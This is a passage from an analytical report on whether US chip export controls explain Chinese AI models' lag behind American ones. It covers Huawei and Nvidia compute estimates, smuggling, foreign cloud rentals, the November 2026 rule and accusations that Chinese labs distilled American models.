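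The camps treat other evidence in much the same way. Feith and FDD take smuggling as a sign that the controls bite, but they could hardly have taken its absence as a sign of failure. Anthropic trusts Chinese executives who complain about chip shortages, but suspects that Chinese officials who call the controls futile are trying to influence American policy. Castro relies on Huawei executives who credit American policy with their company's rise, although Huawei has an obvious reason to tell Washington that the controls have backfired.

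Each of these explanations may be right. Export controls may fail because they leak, and a lag may grow for reasons unrelated to chips. But a change in the lag supports one camp only if that camp predicted it and the other did not, so both have to state their predictions in advance. The table lists claims and the results that would count against them. Only Anthropic's claim comes with its own number and date.

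| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Stopping chip evasion and the copying of models could give the US a 12–24 month lead by 2028 (Anthropic) | Both largely stop, but the lag is still well under 12 months at the end of 2028 |
| Compute is what holds Chinese developers back (Feith, Anthropic) | Their compute falls far below what they had planned, but the lag doesn't grow over the next two generations of models |
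| Capability spreads despite the controls (Lawfare, Triolo) | The lag passes 12 months and stays there for years, even though Chinese developers have enough money and can still learn from American models |
| Selling chips to China would hold back Huawei (Huang) | Nvidia's chips arrive in large numbers and Huawei grows just as fast |
| The controls will speed up China's chip industry (Castro, Chan) | Chinese chips keep falling further behind in both quality and quantity into the 2030s |
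| AI takes a decade or more to change national power (Ding) | A lead of a few months gives one country a large military or economic advantage within a year or two |

Most of these tests require more than a lag estimate. The first two, for example, require independent evidence of how much compute Chinese developers have. Without it, a supporter can always blame a short lag on undetected leaks.

According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), which cites unnamed sources, Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all access to foreign compute. Kimi K2.5 and Kimi K3 were about five and a half months apart, so on the usual schedule the next major model would be due in early 2027. But a late model would be a fair test of the forecast only if that access ends, and the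 November rule still allows small rentals and larger ones with a license.

Such a delay would lengthen the lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as the last. Suppose that every Moonshot model is five months behind when it comes out, and that no other Chinese company does better. If Moonshot releases a model every six months, the lag grows from five months to 11 before the next release and averages eight. If it releases one every 12 months, the lag grows to 17 months and averages 11. A lag measured only on release days would be five months in both cases.

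## Checking whether the controls reduced compute and slowed models

For the export controls to have caused part of China's lag, a chain of four effects must hold:

1. Chinese developers got fewer or worse chips than they would otherwise have bought.
2. This left them with less usable compute.
3. They therefore ran fewer experiments or smaller training runs.
4. Their models came out later or weaker as a result.

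If any of these is false, the lag has other causes, even if the gap in chips is large. The evidence is good for chips, fair for compute, and limited for training runs and models. Customs records and satellite images help researchers count chips, but developers rarely disclose how they use the chips.

### Huawei's chips and Nvidia's

Analysts usually compare chips in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the peak 8-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI rates Huawei's newest AI chip, the Ascend 950, at about half an H100e. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) gives a figure of about 2.5 H100e for Nvidia's B300.

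By this measure, the Ascend 950 is slower than Huawei's 910C from 2025, which Cottier and Bye rate at 0.76. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC reportedly made many of the 910C's processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. For the 950, Huawei relies much more on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, whose process is less mature. US controls keep SMIC from buying the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Larger dies are more likely to contain a defect, so Epoch AI thinks Huawei switched to smaller ones to get more working chips. The 950's lower speed is some of the most direct evidence that the controls made a Chinese chip worse.

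Other ratings are more favorable to Huawei. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* places one version of the Ascend 950 between the H100 and the H200, and at 2.8 times the speed of the H20. But it notes that nobody can verify the 2.8 figure, because Nvidia's chips of that generation do not support the 4-bit arithmetic on which the Ascend 950 is fastest.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia to produce 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so the gap in compute is larger: Huawei's chips would equal 0.88 million H100s and Nvidia's 23 million. Huawei would therefore produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia, or 6% at the top of Epoch AI's range.

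Huawei's production figures are easy to misread because some count dies rather than chips. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reported a plan for 1.6 million dies in 2026, which is about 800,000 chips if each contains two dies. But the exact number doesn't much affect the comparison with Nvidia. TrendForce summarizes a report that assumed Huawei would make two million chips in 2026 and still put its compute at 4% of Nvidia's.

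The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which the US restricted in December 2024. Epoch AI estimates that half of Huawei's 1.5 million chips use slower memory, about 510,000 depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled, and only 240,000 have Chinese high-bandwidth memory. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* is more optimistic about Chinese manufacturing and forecast that SMIC would soon make enough processors, but these would help Huawei little without the memory to go with them. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if it had to use only Chinese memory.

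### Legal purchases

The controls probably affected what Chinese companies could buy more than what Huawei could make. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s between their introduction in 2024 and their restriction in April 2025. These chips provided only about 220,000 H100e of compute, at roughly $80,000 per H100e. At Epoch AI's approximate price of $40,000, a B300 costs $16,000 per H100e. The comparison is a little unfair because the B300 is newer and the H20's fast memory makes it more useful for serving customers than its arithmetic speed suggests. But for training, Chinese companies got much less compute for their money.

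Legal sales then stopped. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* notes that Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the quarter ending in July 2025. Partly for this reason, Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's largest source of AI compute, at least by rated speed, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

After Washington agreed to license the H20 in the summer of 2025, Beijing restricted its import. According to Feith, no H200s had arrived in China by April 2026, four months after President Trump approved them. The American controls are therefore a good explanation for the shortage of legal chips until mid-2025, but they explain only part of it since then.

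The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as an H100, so three million of them would also exceed all the compute inside China at the end of 2025, which was about two million H100 equivalents based on Epoch AI's figures.

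### Smuggled chips

Smuggling has replaced some of the missing chips. Epoch AI estimates that the equivalent of 660,000 H100s had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle estimate is about a third of China's total compute, and the top of the range would be more than half.

Epoch AI based this figure on two estimates. For the first, it added up the cases alleged in indictments and press reports, which came to nearly 300,000 H100e, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling to get a median of 530,000. For the second, it estimated the size of the market inside China from the number of sellers and the volume each might handle, which gave a median of 700,000. The largest unknown is the share of smuggling that is detected, which Epoch AI assumed could be anywhere from 10% to 80%.

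Earlier estimates are broadly similar. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100e through 2025. They add little independent support, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method. Trade records are a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

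FDD's claim that smuggled chips come in small batches fits only part of this evidence. Reporters in China found dozens of sellers, many offering a few dozen or a few hundred chips. But two unproven cases make up nine-tenths of the compute in Epoch AI's list of diversions. One involves employees of the server maker Supermicro, and the other involves the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. If the allegations are true, tens of thousands of chips left the legal supply chain in each case.

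Smuggled chips can cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. This premium is useful evidence of a shortage because it doesn't rely on anyone's statements. Buyers would be unlikely to pay it, and take the legal risk of dealing with smugglers, if they could get enough good chips in other ways.

### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese developer could also use Nvidia's best chips legally without importing them. It could, for example, rent time in a Malaysian data center, send its training data there, and download the finished model. Osawa and Holmes reported in *Google, Microsoft Help Chinese Firms Skirt Ban on Nvidia Chips* that Google's and Microsoft's cloud services were offering Nvidia chips outside China to Chinese customers. Because of such rentals, a developer can lose access to chips at home without losing compute.

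The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that rented foreign compute makes up 23% of China's total in 2026 and could reach 32% in 2027. In *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (2026), the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero cites these figures and adds that two-thirds of the rented compute comes from Southeast Asia. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* notes that cloud providers do not publish how much Chinese customers use, so these estimates are rough. Garcia Herrero estimates that 32% to 63% of data center capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia is linked to China, depending on who the unknown tenants are.

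The rented share of training compute may be higher than 23%, since Garcia Herrero expects losing access to hurt training most. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud* lists the drawbacks of renting as small allocations, slow cross-border connections, limited customization, and sometimes a queue. A developer that can rent a large enough cluster avoids most of these problems.

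### How much usable compute China has

Estimates of the compute gap depend heavily on whether they count chips already installed or those made in one year. *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs and production data to estimate where AI chips have ended up since 2022. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, gives each country's share of frontier compute, using data from Epoch AI and the US central bank. The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimates how US and Chinese output in 2026 would compare if no American chips reached China.

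| What is compared | United States | China | US advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute acquired since 2022 (Epoch AI) | 72% of world total | About 10% | 7 times |
| Frontier AI compute, 2025–26 (MUFG) | 75% | 15% | 5 times |
| Nvidia's and Huawei's output in 2026 (Epoch AI) | 23 million H100e | 0.88 million H100e | 26 times |
| AI compute made in 2026, without exports or smuggling (IFP) | – | – | 21–49 times |
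| Largest data center, against Huawei's in Horinger (Cottier and Bye) | About 1.1 million H100e | 81,000 H100e | 14 times |

China's share of installed compute is uncertain. The data in a Federal Reserve note (2026) include only verified Chinese systems and are therefore lower bounds. Chinese companies may also rent chips in Malaysia or the United States, so the chips installed in China may understate the compute they use. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports two estimates that include Western cloud services. One analyst counted chips and got 2.7 million H100e. A colleague estimated the demand from AI workloads and got 2.8 million, but published a day later and admitted to a good deal of guesswork, so the close agreement is weak support for either figure.

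The Horinger site, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centers in China. Cottier and Bye estimated its power capacity from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, and its chips from Huawei's sales. Their 90% range for its compute is 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents. Only two other Chinese sites they reviewed are likely to match or slightly exceed it.

Horinger reached roughly its present size by August 2026. According to Epoch AI, the world's largest AI data center had 80,000 H100e in August 2024, so China's lag in data centers is about two years. Even at the top of Cottier and Bye's range, it would be 18 months. By the latest estimates, China's models are only two to five months behind. The lag in models is therefore much shorter than the lag in data centers, perhaps because developers rent clusters abroad or need less compute than the largest clusters provide.

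Some of China's compute is also hard to use. Its stock includes several generations of Nvidia chips, three or more generations of Huawei chips, and chips from smaller Chinese designers. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) explains that developers cannot simply combine different companies' chips into one training cluster, because the chips use different software, links and number formats. Developers can still use the smaller designers' chips to run experiments or serve customers, which frees the better ones for training.

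Huawei's chips perform worse in training than their specifications suggest. Cunningham estimates that Nvidia's GB300 has about five times the arithmetic speed of Huawei's Ascend 950DT and about three times its throughput when answering users, but eight to ten times its throughput in frontier training. The gap is wider in training because thousands of chips must constantly exchange results, and a slow or failed machine holds up the others. H100e figures therefore overstate how much training China can do on Huawei's hardware.

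A country's total compute is also a poor measure of how much any one developer has. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* makes this point about the leading American developers. A country with a fifth of another's compute could match it in one training run by giving a single developer a much larger share, but that would leave less for its other developers and for the public.

### Experiments and training runs

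Developers rarely publish their training compute, so Cunningham estimated Kimi K3's with the standard rule of six operations per parameter per token. The model uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token. Moonshot has not disclosed how many training tokens it used, so Cunningham assumed 35 trillion, the figure for a model from another Chinese company, and got about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations.

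Cunningham calculated that such a run would take 49 days on 50,000 Huawei Ascend 950DTs, with a range of 33 to 146 days, and about five days on 50,000 GB300s. Finishing in 30 days would require 81,000 of the Huawei chips. The Horinger site has more than 110,000 chips, mostly 910Cs, which Cunningham considers about as good as the 950DT for training. So a Chinese company with access to the whole site could probably train a model like Kimi K3 in about a month.

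The final run, however, may use a fifth or less of the compute that goes into a model. The rest goes to tests of new designs and data, smaller trial models and later refinement. If the final run uses exactly a fifth, the whole program would occupy 50,000 Ascend 950DTs for about eight months, or the same number of GB300s for less than one month. A company short of chips can keep its final run at full size and cut experiments instead. The finished model would then look normal in size, but the company would miss out on better designs that its researchers couldn't try.

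At least one large training run has used Chinese chips. The delivery company Meituan says it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 domestic accelerators. Meituan disclosed that these had less memory than Nvidia's H800, which suggests they were chips like Huawei's older 910B. Cunningham estimates that the run took about 33 days and finds Meituan's account plausible. But the model is only about as good as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models.

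LongCat shows that large training runs are still possible in China under the controls. Chips may have limited the model, but Meituan could also have built a weaker model for other reasons. According to Cunningham, DeepSeek and Moonshot still seem to reserve Nvidia hardware for their most important runs. This is better evidence that hardware matters, because both companies have a strong incentive to use whatever works best.

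The difference may shrink as training methods change. In reinforcement learning, a model spends most of its time generating answers, and Huawei's chips are least disadvantaged at that kind of work. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro largely by giving Kimi K3 more reinforcement learning. Nobody outside the company knows which chips it used, but this method depends less on the hardware that the controls restrict most tightly.

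### What Chinese companies say about chips

Chinese companies have described a chip shortage for years. In June 2024, *China’s AI companies are reportedly rationing the use of their services* (Lim, 2024) attributed the rationing to a lack of chips. The same year, Liang, DeepSeek's chief executive, called the chip ban a bigger problem than money. In January 2026, eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reported that Chinese technology leaders were tempering expectations about the race with the United States.

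DeepSeek made one of the most specific statements about a compute shortage when it released V4 in April 2026. The company said it could serve very little V4 Pro traffic because its high-end compute was limited, according to Gizchina's *DeepSeek V4 is here*. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek Drops Cheaper V4 AI as Huawei Jumps In* reported that DeepSeek expected relief in the second half of the year, when Huawei would ship more Ascend 950 systems.

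Companies' statements that they lack chips can be self-serving. A company can blame a shortage for slow service or a disappointing model. Claiming a shortage may also help it obtain scarce chips from Beijing, or support a case in Washington for looser controls. But admitting that it cannot serve its best model drives customers away, and praising foreign chips is awkward when the government wants companies to buy Chinese ones.

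DeepSeek's actions are consistent with its statements. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) says the company plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs. That is half of the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, but they would provide only about as much compute as 80,000 H100s.

Huawei has the opposite motive, because it sells the alternative to Nvidia's chips. In August 2025, one of its executives said that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American restrictions, according to Geopolitechs. Huawei's Eric Xu conceded that a single Ascend chip could not match Nvidia's, IEEE ComSoc reported. His statement is more believable because he had nothing to gain from the concession, although he also claimed that Huawei's large multi-chip systems were the most powerful in the world.

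In July 2026, a transcript of Liang's private discussion with investors leaked. Liang reportedly said that DeepSeek had about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 Nvidia chips. He did not expect the public to read this, but he was raising money and had a reason to make the Huawei chips sound adequate. Cunningham considers the four-to-one ratio fair for serving users but much too generous to Huawei's chips for training.

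Even an honest complaint about a chip shortage doesn't show that export controls caused the shortage, because chips are scarce everywhere. Early in 2026, Nvidia's chief executive said of worldwide demand that "we are going to be short", according to IFP. Some Chinese companies would have waited for chips even without the controls. Companies' statements are most useful when they connect the shortage to a particular effect. DeepSeek did this with V4 Pro, and the effect was on service, not on the quality of the model.

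### Costs that a benchmark lag misses

Testing a model takes less compute than serving it to all of a developer's customers. Cunningham estimates that DeepSeek's 16,000 Huawei chips could realistically process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion tokens a day with V4 Pro, or 11 to 17 trillion with mostly V4 Flash, a smaller model. Demand from paying customers is roughly 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day. If these were DeepSeek's only chips for serving customers, it could meet the upper end of that demand only by moving many customers to Flash. That would not change CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag, because CAISI tested V4 Pro.

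Agents make this problem worse. An agent that works on a task for hours uses far more tokens than a person asking a few questions, and a company may want to run thousands of agents at once.

Compute also affects the speed of AI research. A developer that can run more agents and experiments at once will probably find improvements sooner. Those improvements appear in its next model, so a lag measured today may not yet reflect an existing difference in research speed.

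RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argued that the American advantage lay in total compute, even if Chinese models caught up. It predicted that they would catch up in 2025. They did not do so on the ECI, but the argument about compute doesn't depend on that prediction.

### Later or weaker models

China's standstill on the ECI in late 2025 is the closest thing to an observed slowdown. It began a few months after legal H20 sales stopped, so the timing fits a chip shortage. But smuggling increased that year, developers could still rent chips abroad, and models released in late summer might have finished most of their training before the restriction had much effect.

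The recovery is also hard to explain by chips alone. Kimi K2.5 ended the standstill in January 2026, before any H200s had reached China. Moonshot followed it with Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had one of the shortest lags on record. Either the shortage caused the standstill and Moonshot found a way around it within months, perhaps with rented chips, or several Chinese companies happened to have a slow autumn at the same time. There isn't enough public evidence to tell which explanation is right.

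Cunningham concludes that controls can slow Chinese developers and raise their costs, but that they increasingly affect how companies design models and clusters rather than whether they can build them. That is compatible with a lag of a few months, but also with the controls having made little difference to the best model, because a company that redesigns its model to use less compute may lose no time.

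### How long a chip control takes to show up

The memory restriction of December 2024 may not have its full effect on benchmark scores until 2027, more than two years after it began. Huawei had stockpiled foreign memory, which Epoch AI expects to last into 2026. Cottier and Bye assume about four months between the sale of a Huawei chip and its use in a data center, and developers then need months to train and test a model.

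Chips already installed delay the effect further. Suppose the US has 72 units of compute and China 10, as in Epoch AI's shares, and the US doubles its stock every year. Suppose also that China gets no more foreign chips and adds only one twenty-fifth as much compute as the US each year. The US would go from having about seven times China's compute to 11 times after one year and about 15 times after two. The ratio would take many years to approach 25. A study of the lag in the first year would find little change even if the control worked perfectly.

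Doubling seems realistic, because Epoch AI estimates that the world had the equivalent of about 22 million H100s at the end of 2025 and that Nvidia alone will ship about that much compute in 2026. Relaxing the controls can take effect faster than tightening them, because a large shipment of H200s would raise China's compute as soon as data centers installed them.

### The November 2026 rule as a test

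The rule on foreign data centers is a better test than most earlier controls because it removes compute that developers already use. If rented chips have kept the lag short, losing them should slow Chinese developers within a few release cycles. An unchanged lag after a large and lasting loss of compute would greatly weaken the case that chips determine the lag.

The first signs appeared within two weeks. In late November, *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) quoted the head of the trading company Liquid Compute on Asian data centers trying to sell capacity to American customers. Liquid Compute's hourly price for a B300 fell 7%, from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 on November 24, according to The Business Times. On December 1, Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) reported that Nvidia had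 told partners in the region about a temporary suspension of shipments.

These early signs concern the supply of rented chips and don't show how much compute Chinese developers have lost. Part of the price drop may have come before the rule, and new data centers could also have lowered prices. Garcia Herrero suggests watching for canceled leases, Malaysia's server imports, and American licenses for Chinese tenants, which would all be better evidence.

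Unnamed sources say Moonshot expects 12 months or more between major releases, instead of six, if it loses all overseas compute. This forecast concerns how much a loss of compute slows models. Assuming, as a rough approximation, that development time depends only on compute, Moonshot would have to lose half its compute for that time to double. Losing 23%, the estimated share of the country's compute that is rented, would lengthen six months to only about eight. So either Moonshot depends on overseas compute about twice as much as the country as a whole, or it expects a loss of compute to cause disproportionately long delays.

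A forecast like this is weaker evidence than an observed delay, which would at least show that something had slowed Moonshot down, even if it didn't show the cause. Moonshot may never lose all its foreign compute. It also can't know in advance how well its engineers will adapt, and Chinese developers have adapted to earlier restrictions. Its motives are mixed too, because a warning of delays could help opponents of the rule but could also hurt Moonshot with investors, with whom it was discussing a $50 billion valuation in the summer.

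Existing data centers have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a license, and Moonshot will probably have done most of the training for its next major model by then. The following model, due around July, would be the first that Moonshot developed mainly under the rule. If it came out on time, that would be evidence against Moonshot's forecast, but only if the company had actually lost its foreign compute.

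Other changes before then could make the test's result hard to interpret. The trade truce between the United States and China ends on January 10, 2027, and a new deal might weaken the rule. Large H200 shipments could replace the rented chips. American developers are making it harder for others to train on their models' outputs, which is already delaying Z.ai and could delay Moonshot too. Comparing Chinese developers that rented most of their compute abroad with those that mainly use chips at home could help separate these causes. If both groups trained on American models' outputs to a similar extent but only the renters slow down, the rule is the more likely cause.

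## Weighing other causes of the lag

The chip controls are one of many influences on China's lag. Training on American models' outputs, copying known methods and saving compute all bring Chinese models closer to the frontier, so they can hide an effect of the controls. A shortage of money, customers, researchers or data would keep China behind even if its companies could buy any chip they wanted. The measured lag can also change when an American company delays a release, even if nothing changes in China.

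### The accusations of distillation

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. American companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. They object when a competitor does it without permission. Chinese competitors often use fake accounts, since Anthropic, for example, doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An exchange is one request and its answer. Google and OpenAI made similar complaints about Chinese companies that month, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. The numbers in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, were much larger:

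| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

Not every exchange became training data. Z.ai, for example, used many of them to clean up reasoning it had already collected.

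Anthropic also found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as their own. DeepSeek did this to some customers who used outside coding software. An evaluator who tested the models through these companies' services might therefore have partly measured Claude, which would make the lag look shorter than it is. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own servers, which avoided this problem.

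The US government also began alleging distillation over the summer, when Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to improve Kimi K3. In September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI (2026) named six companies in a joint advisory on distillation. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development and said it had significantly shortened development times, but didn't say by how many months.

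Some details in the advisory are hard to reconcile with the release dates. It says DeepSeek distilled American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, and it lists GPT-5 among them. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025, seven months after R1. DeepSeek might have used it for a later version of V3, but the list can't show how much the original R1 owed to American models. The agencies also say that Moonshot extracted a significant amount of Fable 5 data for Kimi K3. Fable 5 had been public for 37 days when Moonshot announced Kimi K3, so its outputs could have influenced only the last stages of training.

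On September 30, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an operation that began in early July and aimed to extract the reasoning that OpenAI's models produce before they answer, which is hidden from users. OpenAI linked part of the operation to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company offered no hard evidence.

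China's foreign ministry called the agencies' accusations "groundless" and credited the country's progress to scientific self-reliance, according to *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026). A Fudan University commentary (2026) describes a White House memo on distillation as an attempt to keep access to frontier AI "aligned with America's own interests". When Reuters asked Moonshot and Z.ai about their use of distillation in November, neither responded immediately.

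### How much distillation helps

The only estimate of distillation's effect in months comes from Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra, whose remarks in July imply that it had shortened the lag by six to nine months. Seth reports no calculation behind the figure, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping distillation.

In experiments, training small models on other models' written reasoning has produced large gains in some cases and little or no gain in others. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers trained a Llama model with three billion parameters on the written reasoning of three American models. Its score on grade-school mathematics rose from under 1% to between 52% and 55%, while training on questions and answers alone raised it only to 3%. On a harder mathematics test, the model scored 12% to 16% with the reasoning and 11% without it.

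*DistillGuard* (2026) started with a more capable Qwen model, which already scored 68.4% on a mathematics test. After training on a larger Qwen model's outputs, it scored 67.8%. When it was trained on only the answers, without the reasoning, it scored 31.4%. Distillation therefore seems to help most when the student model lacks a skill, and hiding the reasoning makes the outputs much less useful.

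Epoch AI examined how much compute distillation saves. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller Qwen models, those models needed several times less pre-training compute to reach a given score on GPQA, and at least a hundred times less on the MATH benchmark. Such a large difference between two tests suggests that part of the gain was narrow. Olmo 3, an American open model, matched or beat similar models with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training method. Epoch AI's weak guess is that distillation can reduce the compute a developer needs severalfold, but not tenfold, across a broad range of skills.

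Converting this into months requires an assumption about how fast AI advances. Effective compute is the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. If a developer's effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, saving a factor of s on training is worth

12 × log(s) / log(g) months.

If compute and efficiency each triple every year, g is 9. A threefold saving then shortens the lag by six months, and a fivefold saving by almost nine. These figures happen to match Chhabra's range, but a different growth rate would give different ones. With g at 9, a tenfold disadvantage in compute would cause a lag of 12.6 months, and a threefold saving from distillation would cut it to 6.6.

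Some people doubt that distillation matters this much. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) argues that the largest gains now come from reinforcement learning, and that another model's outputs can give a model a good start but cannot replace training on its own attempts. DeepSeek showed with an early version of R1 that a model can learn to reason without such a start, though less efficiently. Beren works at Zyphra, an AI company that distills from other models because this is much cheaper than hiring experts.

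Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* also calls distillation useful but not crucial, and doubts that anyone can easily measure its effect on the lag. It estimates that the exchanges Anthropic reported in February gave MiniMax and Moonshot 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model meaningfully. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter for V4. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges in July came after V4's release, so they can't explain how close V4 was to the frontier.

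A developer that uses reinforcement learning can still depend on American models, because the method requires practice tasks and a way to grade the answers. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company Alibaba used Claude to build practice environments, and Z.ai, also Chinese, used it to write tasks and judge outputs. The skeptics are probably right that copying answers can't produce a frontier model, but they may underestimate how much American models help with practice tasks and grading.

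Kimi K3's weakness in hacking may be a sign of distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* points out that Claude's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so a company that trained on Claude's answers would get few examples of hacking. But Kimi K3 was also behind in the hardest mathematics, which those safeguards don't block. Moonshot might instead have put more effort into coding.

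### Why Z.ai's delay is not evidence about chips

Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, in November 2026. On November 26, The Business Times carried a Reuters report that the model was behind schedule. One of the two unnamed sources said the delay was partly due to better safeguards against distillation.

That cause could delay even a company with unlimited chips, because the safeguards restrict its access to training data. The new rule on foreign data centers took effect only on November 19, too late to explain why a model due that month was behind schedule. The same source said Z.ai still hoped to finish by the end of the year, but that the rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Only this further delay, which is a forecast, concerns chips.

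The report is some evidence that distillation had been speeding up Z.ai's work, but it comes from one anonymous person. It also explains the delay only in part, so other causes may have contributed, including a chip shortage that began before the rule. GLM-5.5 is about four times as large as the model behind GLM-5.4, which Z.ai released in the meantime, and an increase that large could itself cause delays.

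Tighter safeguards may have only a temporary effect. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, reports that the safeguards slowed Moonshot's work and that the company began distilling from Google's and Meta's models instead. A test of how much distillation matters would therefore have to track access to all the strong American models, not just Claude and GPT.

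### Following a known path

A follower can save time even without access to the leader's model. It knows that a method works, often has a rough idea of how, and doesn't have to repeat all the failed experiments. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Several companies also built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of o1's compute, though its figure for o1 is speculative.

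Copying the leader helps a follower only up to a point. A company that understood a new method the day it appeared might still need three months for a training run, and the leader would advance in the meantime. Z.ai and MiniMax still use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, so copying hasn't spared them most of the compute that research requires. A follower also cannot overtake the leader by imitation alone.

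On the Artificial Analysis index, the leading Chinese companies have improved faster than American ones since autumn 2025, despite having less compute. The comparison covered only the two fastest-improving Chinese companies. scaling01 thinks they may have improved faster because catching up is easier than finding new capabilities, but distillation, training aimed at popular tests and luck are also possible explanations.

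Chinese developers also learn from one another. In *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, the blogger aiproem relays the view that DeepSeek supplies a nearly frontier-level base model and other companies close the remaining gap with further training. If so, DeepSeek's chips indirectly help companies that could never afford to train such a model themselves. American companies can also read DeepSeek's papers and use its weights, so open publication shortens the lag only if Chinese companies benefit more.

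The speed at which companies outside China catch up is a good check on the follower's advantage. If a company that can buy any chip it wants also stays about six months behind the leader, much of China's lag may be the time it takes to follow.

### More efficient training

Some analysts attribute China's progress to efficiency rather than distillation. Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, told Osmonbekov that Chinese developers had cut the computation needed for the attention mechanism by a factor of about ten. Attention is only one part of a model, so the computation needed to train the whole model falls by less than that. The saving is largest when the model processes a long text.

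Osmonbekov also quotes Ameya Kanitkar, a founder of the software company Larridin, who found that Chinese models handled about 75% of engineering tasks "reasonably well" at a fifth of the cost of American ones. But price depends on profit margins as well as efficiency, so a low price is weak evidence of efficient training.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 is not especially efficient in every respect. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, while scaling01 infers from remarks by the head of the coding company Cursor that Claude Opus 4.8 has roughly 1.5 trillion. If that is right, Moonshot needed a larger model to beat Opus 4.8 on some tests.

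Epoch AI doubts that companies with little compute discover better methods faster than those with a lot. A shortage of compute pushes companies to take risks on ideas that save it, but they also need compute to test those ideas, and some ideas only help in very large models. OpenAI and Google produced many of the most important advances, including the transformer (the design behind modern language models) and reasoning models.

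Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of a developer's saving comes from efficient methods and how much from distillation. DeepSeek published a training cost of $5.6 million for V3, but the NSA, CISA and FBI call this figure misleading because it leaves out the value of data taken from American models. Other developers could test the claim by using DeepSeek's published methods without any American outputs. If they got similar results with similar amounts of compute, the saving would come from the methods.

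### Money, customers, researchers and data

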